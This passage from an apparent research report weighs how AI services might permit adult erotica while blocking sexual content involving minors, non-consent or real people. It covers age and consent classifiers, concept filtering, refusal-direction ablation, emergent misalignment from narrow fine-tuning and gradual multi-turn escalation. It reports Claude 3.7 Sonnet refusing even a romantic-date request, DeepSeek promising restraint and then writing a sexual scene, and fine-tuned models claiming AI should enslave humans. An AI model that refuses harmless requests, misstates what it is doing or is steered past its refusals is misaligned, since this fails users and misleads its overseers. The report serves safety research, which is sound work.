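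The sample also suggests that about one in six sexual texts concerned minors, far above the 2% of sexual requests that the worked example assumed for all three prohibited categories combined. The one-in-six estimate is based on about 14 texts from 2022, when OpenAI's users were mostly developers, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT today.

### Age in images

Sixteen paediatric endocrinologists, whose work includes assessing physical maturity, looked at ten pictures of adult women from lawful pornographic sites that promote youthful looks. In 69% of their 160 judgements, they put the woman under 18. They disagreed widely about how much weight to give each physical feature.

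*The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a later comparison of lay people with forensic pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists. Both groups did poorly at telling whether sexually mature females in pornography were under or over 18, and the doctors did no better than the lay people. This is partly because children enter puberty at very different ages.

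The endocrinologists saw no minors, so their study could measure only how often they mistook adults for minors. The women they saw were also close to the hardest possible cases, because the sites had selected them for looking young. Experts estimating the ages of people up to 18 from their faces have been off by 1.63 years on average, and software by slightly less. An error of that size can easily lead someone to judge a 17-year-old an adult, but will rarely do so with a ten-year-old.

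Even an X-ray leaves some doubt about a person's age. *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination* reports an average error of about eight months for software that estimated age from hand and wrist X-rays of people aged 15 to 19. It recommends reporting the probability that a person is over 18 instead of a yes-or-no answer.

A classifier's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many people in the test are near 18. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives results for a classifier built to keep users of the company's video generator, Sora, from animating pictures of real children. In a test on 4,974 images, it flagged 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children (a recall of 97.9%) and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic adults (2.6%). (OpenAI prints an accuracy of 99.28% for realistic adults, but its own counts give 97.4%. It seems to have swapped the figures for realistic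 and fictitious adults.) OpenAI did not publish the ages of the people in the pictures. If most of the children were under 12, the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier recognises teenagers.

In the same document, OpenAI reports that Sora's safeguards blocked 97.6% of about 200 requests for nudity and suggestive content. On these figures, the company recognised realistic depictions of children about as reliably as sexual requests. This is evidence against the premise that age is harder to recognise, at least in photographs and for children who clearly look underage.

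OpenAI's classifier flagged only 323 of 1,050 pictures of fictitious children, such as cartoons and sketches. OpenAI counted these flags as errors because Sora's rules allowed non-sexual pictures of fictitious children, and they account for most of the shortfall in the classifier's reported precision of 81%. A service that permits erotic drawings of adults would need a classifier that recognises drawn children, since sexual drawings of children are prohibited too. The test didn't measure how well OpenAI's classifier would have done this if it had been trained to.

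OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a newer classifier for ChatGPT's image generator, which labels each uploaded picture as showing a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or neither. OpenAI tuned it to label borderline cases as children. It correctly labelled 97% of the children in the test but only 77.6% of the adults, so it mislabelled about 206 of the 919 adults. It labelled only about 1% of photorealistic people as neither, so it must have labelled roughly a fifth of the adults as children.

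That mistake mattered little for OpenAI, because it only stopped a user from editing the photograph the classifier had mislabelled. On a service that permits adult images, the same setting would block roughly a fifth of the permitted pictures of adults, if those pictures resembled the test images. This would mainly affect young-looking adults. It could also affect some racial groups more than others, since OpenAI acknowledges that age-prediction models may systematically underestimate the age of people from some groups.

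Newer tools may make this trade-off less severe. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, in the company's early internal tests, its new classifier for CSAM images flagged 48% fewer images than the existing system while finding about as many abusive ones. According to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*, human reviewers confirmed 72% of its alerts on images from real traffic as previously unknown CSAM. If the tests are comparable, only about 37% of the older system's alerts were correct. Reviewers would have far fewer images to check, but none of these figures measures the share of all abusive images that either system catches, and the older system may have missed many that the new one also misses.

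### People without a true age

A generated person has no date of birth, so a test of an age classifier can only measure whether it agrees with people who looked at the same picture. Those people will often disagree about figures who seem to be in their late teens. A workable rule for synthetic images has to be about apparent age, and the company has to decide how much older than 18 a figure must look. Requiring every figure to look at least 25, for example, would make it rare to miss one who looks like a minor, but would also exclude many pictures of adults.

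An author can state a fictional character's age and then contradict it, for example by calling her an adult but giving her the body, speech and daily routine of a child. If the company goes by the stated age, the rule is easy to apply but prevents little, because the user chooses the number. If it goes by the description, the classifier has to weigh details that many adults share, such as being short or living with parents. Some common words are also ambiguous. SpaceXSI, when it was still xAI, told Grok that "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily imply someone underage.

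The age may also be somewhere else in the story. A character can grow up between chapters or remember something from childhood in the middle of a scene between adults. A filter that scores one message at a time may lack the sentence that settles the matter, while a model with the whole conversation available may have it. (Predicting the age of the user is a separate task with errors of its own.)

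### Consent

A single passage often can't show whether the people in it consent. Suppose two adult characters agree in the first chapter to act out a scene in which one of them resists. A filter that scores only the later scene could wrongly classify it as non-consensual because the agreement isn't in the text it scores. It can also make the opposite mistake if both characters seem willing but one was threatened several chapters earlier.

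Reading the whole story helps, but scenes in which characters agree to act out non-consent remain difficult because the company has to decide what its rule prohibits. A rule against depicting rape would permit such a scene because the characters agreed to it, while a rule against eroticised resistance would prohibit it regardless. Until the company decides, two reviewers who understand the story equally well could reach different verdicts.

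Consent is even harder to recognise in a live chat, because the user is one of the participants. They may agree to a scene in advance and later write a refusal that could be part of the role-play or a real request to stop. The model's character can't consent in any ordinary sense, so the company also has to say whose consent counts.

OpenAI's moderation tools offer little help in recognising consent. The third level of the scale used by Markov and colleagues covers acts that could be illegal in real life, which would presumably include rape, but their classifier had no separate score for that level. OpenAI's current developer guide lists 13 categories, none of which concerns sexual consent. A developer who wanted to permit erotica but forbid non-consensual content could use the "sexual" score to find the erotica, but would have to build a separate check for non-consent.

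Fan fiction offers some training data for recognising age and consent. Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction site, asks writers to label their stories with standard warnings, including ones for rape or non-consent and for underage sex. In *Trigger Warnings* (2022), Wolska, Schröder and colleagues used these labels to train classifiers, but only for violence, the most common warning. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, ranged from 0.585 to 0.798. If precision and recall were equal, the best classifier missed about a fifth of the violent stories, and about a fifth of its flags were wrong.

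Violence is probably easier to recognise than non-consent, because the text usually describes a fight explicitly. But Wolska and colleagues used older kinds of model, so their scores are better read as a lower bound on what companies' current models can do. The labels are also imperfect, because writers on the site may decline to give warnings, and their idea of what needs one may differ from a company's rule.

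A label on a whole novel also doesn't show a company which part to block. Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024), in *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, therefore collected 4,135 shorter English passages and had each annotated for one of eight common warnings. They tested both classifiers trained on such passages and models that had seen only a few examples. They concluded that automatic classification was "challenging but feasible" and that the annotation was subjective. A better classifier can't remove disagreement between human readers about a passage. The company can reduce it by writing more precise instructions, as Markov and colleagues did for their annotators, with regular meetings about borderline cases. This makes the labels more consistent but doesn't make the underlying rule any better.

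### Identity

How easily a system can recognise a real person depends on what the user supplies. A famous name is strong evidence that the request is about a real person, and a company can keep a list of such names. A private person's name is almost no evidence, because a request for a story about a real colleague called Emma Clarke looks the same as a novelist's request about an invented character with that name. Adding her job and town does little to distinguish the two, since novelists also give such details for their characters.

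Uploaded photographs are much easier to judge. The classifier that OpenAI built for ChatGPT's image generator recognised 99% of photorealistic people in its test, and 90.5% of the pictures it flagged did contain one. A rule against sexual edits of any photorealistic person would only require detecting that such a person is present. It would also block edits of wholly computer-generated people, which harm no real person, but this is a fairly small loss. For uploads, identity therefore seems no harder to judge than whether an image is sexual.

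A model can't check whether the person in a photograph has given permission. A user may write that the woman in the photograph is his wife and that she agrees, or that the picture shows the user herself, but the photograph looks the same whether or not this is true. Even if a company confirmed that the face belonged to the account holder, it would need to know when the picture was taken, since an adult can upload a picture of herself at 16. Comparing faces across those years is error-prone. *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children* reports that people who compare faces professionally judged pairs of photographs correctly 81.8% of the time on average. Their accuracy ranged from 59% to 95% and was best for older children and for photographs taken closer together in time.

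OpenAI tried to prevent its earlier DALL·E image models from producing any picture of a public figure. In March 2025, it began to allow pictures of adult public figures in ChatGPT, with erotic content still forbidden, and let public figures opt out. An opt-out requires the person depicted to act, and a private person may never learn that there is something to opt out of.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a stricter rule: the company blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo. Because the product recorded consent, no classifier had to infer it from a picture or a claim. OpenAI still did not allow sexual videos of people who had opted in. A more permissive service could extend the opt-in system to sexual videos, but it would need separate consent for sexual use and a way to withdraw it. OpenAI has since closed Sora, on April 26, 2026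 according to its updated announcement, *Sora 2 is here*.

### How well a full ban catches the prohibited categories

The worked example assumed that a sexual-content filter catches prohibited requests as reliably as other sexual requests. OpenAI's results for Sora 2 partly test this assumption, because they separate sexual content with a real person's likeness from sexual content without one. The safeguards blocked 98.4% of violating videos with a likeness and 96.0% of those without, so the miss rate was less than half as high for videos with a likeness. This favours a ban, but OpenAI applied extra safeguards to videos of real people. Part of the protection therefore came from recognising real people, which a permissive service could also do.

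Results for newer image models are less useful here because OpenAI groups all sexual content together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports how often deliberately difficult sexual prompts led to a prohibited image on the user's screen. The rate was 0.52% for the larger of two new models, 1.04% for the smaller one and 2.07% for their predecessor. These percentages fit one, two and four failures in 193 prompts, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between them. The company says it runs extra evaluations for categories involving minors, but this document gives no separate score for them. "Compromising depictions of real people" fall under "Other", along with religious satire and attempts to break the safeguards.

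In the same results, the larger model's safeguards blocked an unsafe generation for about 89% of the sexual prompts, and only about 10% of those prompts produced a safe image. Across all subjects, 77% of prompts produced a safe image. The outcome for sexual images therefore depends heavily on blocking, and a company that loosened its filters to allow adult nudity could not rely on the image model itself to produce safe images instead.

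OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, an earlier model, gives some evidence on whether layers of enforcement miss the same images. Out of 685 prohibited images, the check on the finished image missed 87, the check on the prompt missed 156, and both missed 27. If the two checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 20. In the version that reasons before it draws, both missed 58 of 464, compared with an expected 56. Both results are fairly close to independence. But the images covered violence, hate and every other prohibited subject as well as sex, so the result may not hold for figures of uncertain age.

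### Measured over-blocking

OpenAI also measures how often its image safeguards refuse requests that the rules allow. In 2025 tests on erotic content, the safeguards on ChatGPT's image generator refused 11.6% of allowed requests written by human testers and 14.1% of those generated by software. OpenAI forbade erotic images, so the allowed requests were for other images, though many were presumably close to what it forbade. Sora 2 had lower rates, wrongly blocking 3.8% of allowed videos in the sexual category without a likeness and 2.4% of those with one.

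In the human-written set for ChatGPT, adding the chat model's own refusals to the filters reduced the failure rate on prohibited requests from 2.9% to 2.1%, but raised the share of allowed requests refused from 8.8% to 11.6%. This may be a good tradeoff for a company that worries mostly about deepfakes.

Testers write these prompts to be difficult, so ordinary users should get fewer wrong refusals. When OpenAI tested the same system with prompts that reflected real-world use across all its safety categories, it refused only 0.7% of allowed requests. The worked example uses a 1% error rate for the sexual filter on ordinary conversations, which looks reasonable by comparison, although OpenAI's figure is for images and covers more than sexual content.

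None of these tests gives a separate rate for sexual health, survivors' accounts or literature, the cases that critics of over-blocking care about most. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could give a text a higher sexual score just because it contained the word "her", and balanced training examples did not fully remove this bias. A gynaecology leaflet or a novel about a woman's marriage could therefore be scored too high, because it would use that word many times.

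OpenAI's current definition of sexual content covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and excludes sex education and wellness. A survivor's account of childhood abuse should therefore pass, even though it describes sex and a minor. But the classifier has to infer the writer's purpose from the words, and OpenAI warns developers that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. The company advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not automatic decisions to block. A developer who follows this advice can have a person review such an account before refusing it.

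## What training a model to produce erotica does to its other refusals

The worked example used guesses for how often a model would refuse prohibited requests: 90% if it was trained to write erotica and 95% if it was trained under a ban. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the real rates. Someone would have to train a model on consensual erotica and then measure how often it produces content in each of the three prohibited categories. OpenAI reportedly had trouble with sexual training data while preparing its adult mode, so it may know more than it has published.

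The existing experiments bear on this question only by analogy. Researchers have filtered the training data of image models, studied how refusal works inside language models, and trained models on other narrow subjects, such as insecure code. The closest study tested written rules that could permit sexual content, but it treated all sexual content as one category.

### Image models that combine what they have learned

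An image model can combine things it has only seen separately. If it has seen cats and spacesuits, it can probably draw a cat in a spacesuit. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce sexual images of children, even if its training data contained no CSAM.

For this reason, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) advises developers to keep pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Meta (2024) gave the same reason when it adopted Thorn's principles, and Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits to separating the two kinds of material. Under this advice, developers can still train a model on adult sexual content as long as they don't train the same model on pictures of children.

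Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well concept filtering works when the developer removes children from the training data. They chose to filter out children rather than sexual content because they considered "child" a narrower and less ambiguous concept than "sexually explicit conduct", for which they thought effective filters would be hard to build. This is some evidence against the premise that age is harder to judge than whether something is sexual.

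They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures with children in one dataset, but it also wrongly flagged 35.0% of the pictures without children. In a dataset of billions of pictures, it would miss millions that contain children.

They then trained image models from scratch on two datasets, one of about 2.3 million pictures and one of about 34 million, with and without the filter. Experiments on CSAM itself would have been illegal and unethical, so they tested whether the models could produce a child wearing glasses, and recruited people to judge the results. Their measure of difficulty was the number of attempts someone needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *r*, this is the smallest *n* for which

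1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, only a few more than the unfiltered ones. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of a little over 22% per attempt. The model trained on the larger dataset needed nine, probably because the filter had left about 519,000 pictures of children in that dataset and about 9,800 in the smaller one.

Judges put the average age of the children the models drew at about 15 with the filter and between seven and eight without it. But brief further training on 1,000 pictures of children removed most of the difference in difficulty. Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps its model on its own servers, and none when it publishes the model for anyone to download and retrain.

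A perfect filter might do better. Researchers simulated one by asking an existing image model for a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. The model never produced the character from a prompt, but it did so easily after further training on 200 pictures. This test probably overstates how well perfect filtering would work, because a new cartoon creature resembles little in the training data, whereas children look a good deal like adults.

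The study did not compare a model trained on adult sexual content with one trained without it, so it doesn't directly test spillover. It also used glasses in place of sexual conduct, and a model may combine one with children more easily than the other. It does show that an image developer who keeps pornography in the training data can't rely on a child filter alone. A developer who bans sexual content could remove the pornography instead, but this isn't fully reliable either. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out the pictures that scored highest for sexual content, and according to Creţu and colleagues, other researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit images.

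Removing images of children from the training data also makes a model less general. In one of the two datasets, the filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and the mothers it drew looked older. A company that wants both family pictures and adult images could train a separate model for each and restrict the adult one to verified adults, but it would have to train and maintain both.

Thorn wrote in a later review of its principles that more companies need to guard against combination, which "continues to be a real risk." It also warned that generic filters for adult content can miss signs specific to CSAM, so a company also needs a CSAM classifier for its training data.

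Thorn recommends the separation for images, video and audio, and doesn't mention text. The same rule would be hard to apply to a language model that writes erotica, because its training data would have to exclude any text that includes children, and they appear in novels, news reports, medical advice and most accounts of family life. For text, a developer therefore has to rely mostly on the model's refusals and on filters.

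### Whether refusal is one switch or several

As a language model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues compared the activations for harmful and harmless instructions:

refusal direction = average activations for harmful instructions − average activations for harmless ones

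Arditi and colleagues (2024) tested chat models that refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When they removed this direction from the models' activations, the models refused far less and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too.

If a single mechanism controls all of a model's refusals, a company that weakened it until the model wrote erotica would also weaken the model's other refusals. The company could instead leave the mechanism intact and train the model to treat erotica about adults as harmless, so that requests for it no longer trigger a refusal.

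A later result suggests that this is possible in principle. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful after an attack had stopped it from refusing. Training a model to permit erotica would then only need to change the first step, the judgement that erotica is harmful. But the training could still change this judgement for prohibited sexual content as well.

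*Minionese* also reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each produce refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a rule for a single category. It used three models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It calculated a separate direction for each of 11 groups of requests, including hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, and questions too incomplete to answer.

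The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but adding any of them had almost the same effect. On Google's Gemma model, adding each of the 11 directions at full strength made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal.

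Removing a direction is the better analogy for permission, and its effects were more selective. Removing the direction for inappropriate topics made the three models stop refusing only 2.2%, 16.0% and 1.3% of the harmful requests they had refused before. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 groups raised those figures to 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The narrow change therefore left most refusals in place, but the refusals clearly had a large shared component that a broader change could damage.

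Joad and colleagues also found that removing the direction calculated from general safety requests made refusals collapse across the other safety groups, while the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, which show that removing the same direction reversed at most 14.1% of refusals. If the collapse is the more accurate result, similar categories share most of their refusal mechanism. That would be a problem for gated permission, because erotica and prohibited sexual content are more alike than most pairs of categories in the study.

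None of the 11 groups separated erotica about adults from the three prohibited categories. A company would also use training to permit erotica, which can change many parts of a model at once.

### Side effects of narrow training

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. A model fine-tuned to produce erotica could learn a broader rule than the developer intended, such as "write whatever sexual scene the user asks for".

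*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports experiments on a problem much like this one. The researchers trained models on examples that were each acceptable in their own context, then tested them in a different context where the same behaviour was inappropriate. In tests on gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. In tests on privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. In tests on physical safety, it rose by no more than 6.3 percentage points for the Llama models, but these models had done badly there from the start.

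Erotica fits this pattern. An explicit scene is acceptable when both characters are adults and prohibited when one is a child, so a company could check every story in its training data, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a model that refuses less. But the researchers chose test contexts that matched the behaviour they had trained, so they measured how bad the effect can be, not how large it usually is. They also didn't test a model trained at the same time on prohibited requests paired with refusals.

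Other research concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models' answers to questions unrelated to code then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

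Later experiments produced the same effect with other kinds of bad advice. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes a 14-billion-parameter model that became broadly misaligned after a single small addition to it was trained on bad advice. The post gives misalignment rates of 9.5% for advice on sport, 16% for medicine and 21.5% for finance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that training on incorrect advice in many domains made models broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice in the same domains did not. When they mixed the two, the result depended on the proportion of incorrect answers.

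Training a model on erotica could affect it like training on the correct advice or like training on the incorrect advice. A consensual love scene deceives and harms no one, which suggests that training on it should be as harmless as training on secure code. However, a safety-trained model may have learned to treat explicit sex as forbidden. If so, training it to write erotica might teach it to ignore prohibitions in general.

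Two informal experiments lend this some support. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes fine-tuning a version of GPT on scatological but harmless answers. The model occasionally gave harmful answers to the questions that Betley and colleagues had used, for example by encouraging a user to mix household cleaning products. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports a related effect from swearing. Its author wanted to know what happens when a model learns behaviour that many people do not consider immoral but most developers train against. Sexually explicit content was one example, and the author had meant to start with it but ran into problems.

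These are blog posts about single experiments, and scoring is a known weakness in this kind of work because another language model usually classifies the answers as misaligned or not. In a discussion below *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, its author agreed that a 2023 paper on harmless fine-tuning had found larger safety losses, but pointed out that the paper's judge model used fairly strict rules. A swearing model could look worse than it is if the judge model penalizes its tone. For erotica, an experimenter could easily avoid this problem by counting prohibited outputs directly.

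There is also evidence that developers can prevent or reverse the damage. After training on insecure code made a model misaligned, OpenAI's researchers completely suppressed the misalignment by training the model on 200 harmless examples. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of sample answers. The effect was strongest in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This weakly suggests that a company should teach a model the three prohibitions before or while teaching it erotica.

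Another precaution is to train on pairs of similar requests that need different answers. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal Tokens* for the opposite problem, where refusals spread too far. When they trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended, it also began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. The spread disappeared when they added one similar but answerable question for every refusal. A developer that permits erotica could do the same with pairs of scenes that differ only in a character's age or consent, although nobody seems to have published a test of this.

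### Methods for permitting one category

Jain and colleagues developed their method so that a company could adjust refusals by category. During training, they began every refusal with a marker for one of five categories, and every normal answer with a different marker. The model learned to predict the marker first. The company can then set how probable each category's refusal marker has to be before the model uses it, without retraining.

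They tested this on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Suppressing the marker for one category generally reduced refusals in that category and had little effect on the others. Making the model stricter in the two categories where it refused least raised refusals in those categories by about five and eight percentage points. Refusals of unsafe requests barely changed, from 99.2% to 98.7%, and wrong refusals of similar but acceptable requests rose from 11.6% to 11.9%. When they applied the same threshold to a model with a single marker for all refusals, wrong refusals rose much more, from 13.3% to 22.8%.

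The method failed for one category, requests that treat the model as a person with opinions or a body. Many of these requests could also fit other categories, so when the researchers suppressed one marker, the model often refused under another. A request for a stock tip, for example, could fall under safety or under questions that need live information.

With erotica, this kind of failure would be fairly safe. After the company suppressed the erotica marker, the model could still use the marker for minors to refuse a story that might involve one. The opposite mistake is more serious, since a model that took a prohibited story for ordinary erotica would write it. Jain and colleagues put all unsafe requests in one category, so their results don't show how often a model would confuse prohibited stories with ordinary erotica. By the judge's count, their model also answered after a refusal marker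 in 29 of 1,048 cases, though many of those answers began with a disclaimer.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, replaced the markers with written rules. A company describes in plain language what it permits, and the model receives this description, which users can't change, before each conversation. The researchers trained the model on about 122,000 examples, each with a rule, a request, a better answer and a worse one. To decide which answer was better, they gave a small penalty for risky content that the rule permitted, a larger one for failing to answer, and the largest for content that the rule forbade.

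They left three categories, including sexual content, out of the training to test whether the model could follow rules about subjects it had not been trained on. The tests used 3,200 requests, some permitted, some forbidden and some a mixture of both. The table shows the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as shares of all its answers.

| Method | Helpful and permitted, practised categories | Helpful but forbidden, practised categories | Helpful and permitted, new categories | Helpful but forbidden, new categories |
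|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule, no special training | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Trained on better answers only | 47.5% | 17.2% | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| Trained on better and worse answers | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| The same, and the model checks its own answers | 45.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% |

In the new categories, full training almost tripled the share of helpful, permitted answers, but it also almost tripled the share of forbidden ones. The model gave roughly five permitted answers for every forbidden one both before and after training, so it answered more often without getting much better at distinguishing the two. If erotica training had the same effect on a company's model, the spillover would be more forbidden answers in other categories.

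On four general safety benchmarks, though, the trained model and the original both averaged 98.7%. The trained model had learned to follow permissions while still refusing ordinary harmful requests. This is the best available evidence that permitting one kind of content need not weaken refusals of other kinds. It does not show whether the same holds for erotica, because the study treated sexual content as a single category, and the model never had to permit sex between adults while refusing a similar scene with a child.

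In the second row of the table, models trained only on better answers broke the rules two to three times as often as models also trained on worse ones. A developer that plans to train on good erotica alone would therefore want to add examples of stories that the model must not write, or at least of requests that it must refuse. For sexual content about minors, such examples raise legal problems.

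Zhang and colleagues also wrote a smaller test by hand, with 200 requests under five realistic rules. One rule was for a game developer that permits some sexual and violent content, depending on the game and its audience. Human judges found that 77.0% of the trained model's answers were helpful and permitted, and 8.0% were helpful but forbidden. Mixed requests, which resemble a long erotic story in which only one scene breaks the rule, were particularly difficult, but the test had only 21 of them.

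A company can also give the written rule to a separate classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, so a developer can change the rule without retraining it. The last row of the table roughly indicates the effect such a check can have. Zhang and colleagues had the model judge its own answers against the rule and replaced the ones it rejected with refusals. In the new categories, this cut the share of forbidden answers from 8.0% to 4.0%, but it also removed about one in seven of the helpful, permitted answers.

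## Escalation from permitted to prohibited content within a conversation

The training experiments mostly scored one answer to one request. But erotica with a chatbot usually develops over many messages, and a model that refuses a prohibited request in the first message might still write the same content thirty messages into a story. *Escalation* is a shift over several turns from permitted towards prohibited content.

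### Why permission might matter over many turns

Under gated permission, a conversation can be explicit without breaking any rule. A single fact about the people in it, such as an age, a refusal or a real name, can then make it prohibited. Under a ban, the conversation would first have to become explicit, which would already break the rules.

Each message in a story differs little from the one before, so a filter that scores messages separately may flag none of them. The model's own behaviour may also shift, because it generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, and a long explicit passage makes another explicit passage a likely continuation.

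Some invented figures show how much a ban might help. Suppose 1,000 users a month try to lead a model towards prohibited content by degrees, starting from a story about adults:

prohibited conversations = attempts × share that become explicit × share of explicit ones that become prohibited

Suppose that 1,000 conversations would become explicit if the model permitted it, and that 4% of those would go on to prohibited content. Permission then leads to 40 failures. A ban that stops 95% of the conversations from becoming explicit would lead to only 2 failures at the same rate, but the rate would probably be higher. The 50 conversations that still become explicit involve the most persistent users and a model that has already broken one rule. The developer may also have given the model little training in how to behave during an explicit scene, since it was never supposed to write one. If 40% of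 those 50 conversations go on to prohibited content, the ban leads to 20 failures, half as many as permission.

Users can also escalate gradually under a ban on explicit content, without passing through adult erotica. They can begin with a romance or a serious novel about abuse, either of which the ban may allow. The ban makes them start further from the prohibited content, and how much further depends on how strictly the company treats romance.

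### How four chatbots handled increasingly intimate requests

Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, compared flat refusal with more graduated behaviour in four models. In April and May 2025, Lai sent each model 20 role-play requests, five at each of four levels from romantic to graphic, and scored the replies from 0 (complete refusal) to 4 (a description of sexual activity). Lai also asked each model eight educational questions about sex and four unrelated ones.

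Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 role-play requests, including one about planning a romantic date. GPT-4o wrote detailed romantic scenes, but as the requests became more explicit, it politely declined and offered something milder. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied at the two lowest levels of explicitness, gave mixed replies at the third and refused all five graphic requests. DeepSeek-V3 accepted some requests and refused others at the same level. It sometimes promised to keep things respectful and then wrote a sexual scene in the same reply.

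The flat refusal is the easiest to predict and gives a user nothing to build on, but it also blocks harmless requests. GPT-4o's replies suggest that a model can apply a graduated rule fairly consistently. Gemini's mixed replies at the third level show that a threshold can produce different answers to similar requests near the line. In a long conversation, a user can stay near the line and keep trying. Under gated permission, the uncertain cases would concern age and consent instead of explicitness.

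Lai gave Gemini and DeepSeek the top score of 4 on one mildly suggestive request, meaning that both models replied more explicitly than the user had asked. A model can therefore cause some of the escalation itself. A company that permits erotica would have to train its model not to escalate on its own, as well as to refuse when the user escalates.

The study is weak evidence about escalation, because Lai scored how explicit separate replies to separate requests were. At least one score also seems inconsistent, since Lai quotes a DeepSeek reply as an example of explicit engagement but lists a score of 1, a polite refusal, for the same request. With only five requests per level, one wrong score could noticeably change a model's result. DeepSeek also tended to promise restraint and then comply, so a test that graded only the opening of each reply would count such replies as refusals.

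### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on difficult conversations that resemble real traffic, including a category for sexual content about minors. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates are not estimates for ordinary use. The score is the share of responses that comply with OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI turns off the surrounding filters to measure the model alone.

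GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, scored lower than its predecessor on sexual content about minors, but OpenAI found the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Luna and the mid-sized GPT-6 Sol both improved significantly on a test of erotic requests that combined text and images.

A rise in the miss rate may be real even if it isn't statistically significant. In a test with 400 conversations per model, for example, the miss rate would have to rise from 5% to about 10% before the test was likely to detect the change. A company that began to permit erotica could therefore find "no significant regression" in a test of that size even if its miss rate had risen by half.

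OpenAI also tests its models against automated attackers that respond to the model's answers and adjust over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands all of a given number of attempts. This measures the risk from persistent users better than an average over single attempts does. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, a user who made 40 of them would succeed at least once about 18% of the time.

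Astra did better than earlier models in this test, and much better on a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. For severe violence, the share of attacks that failed rose from 48.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 98.3% with Astra. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. Still, it suggests that training against determined users can have a large effect, possibly larger than any effect of permitting erotica. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores may come from refusing more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

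The improvement has not been steady. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, recounts that OpenAI found the next models in the series less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. A company that permits adult sexual content would have to repeat its tests on long erotic conversations for every new model.

Anthropic reports results for single messages and longer conversations separately. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's child-safety results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. In multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. A model can evidently improve in long conversations about one subject and get worse in those about another, so an overall multi-turn score is weak evidence about sexual content.

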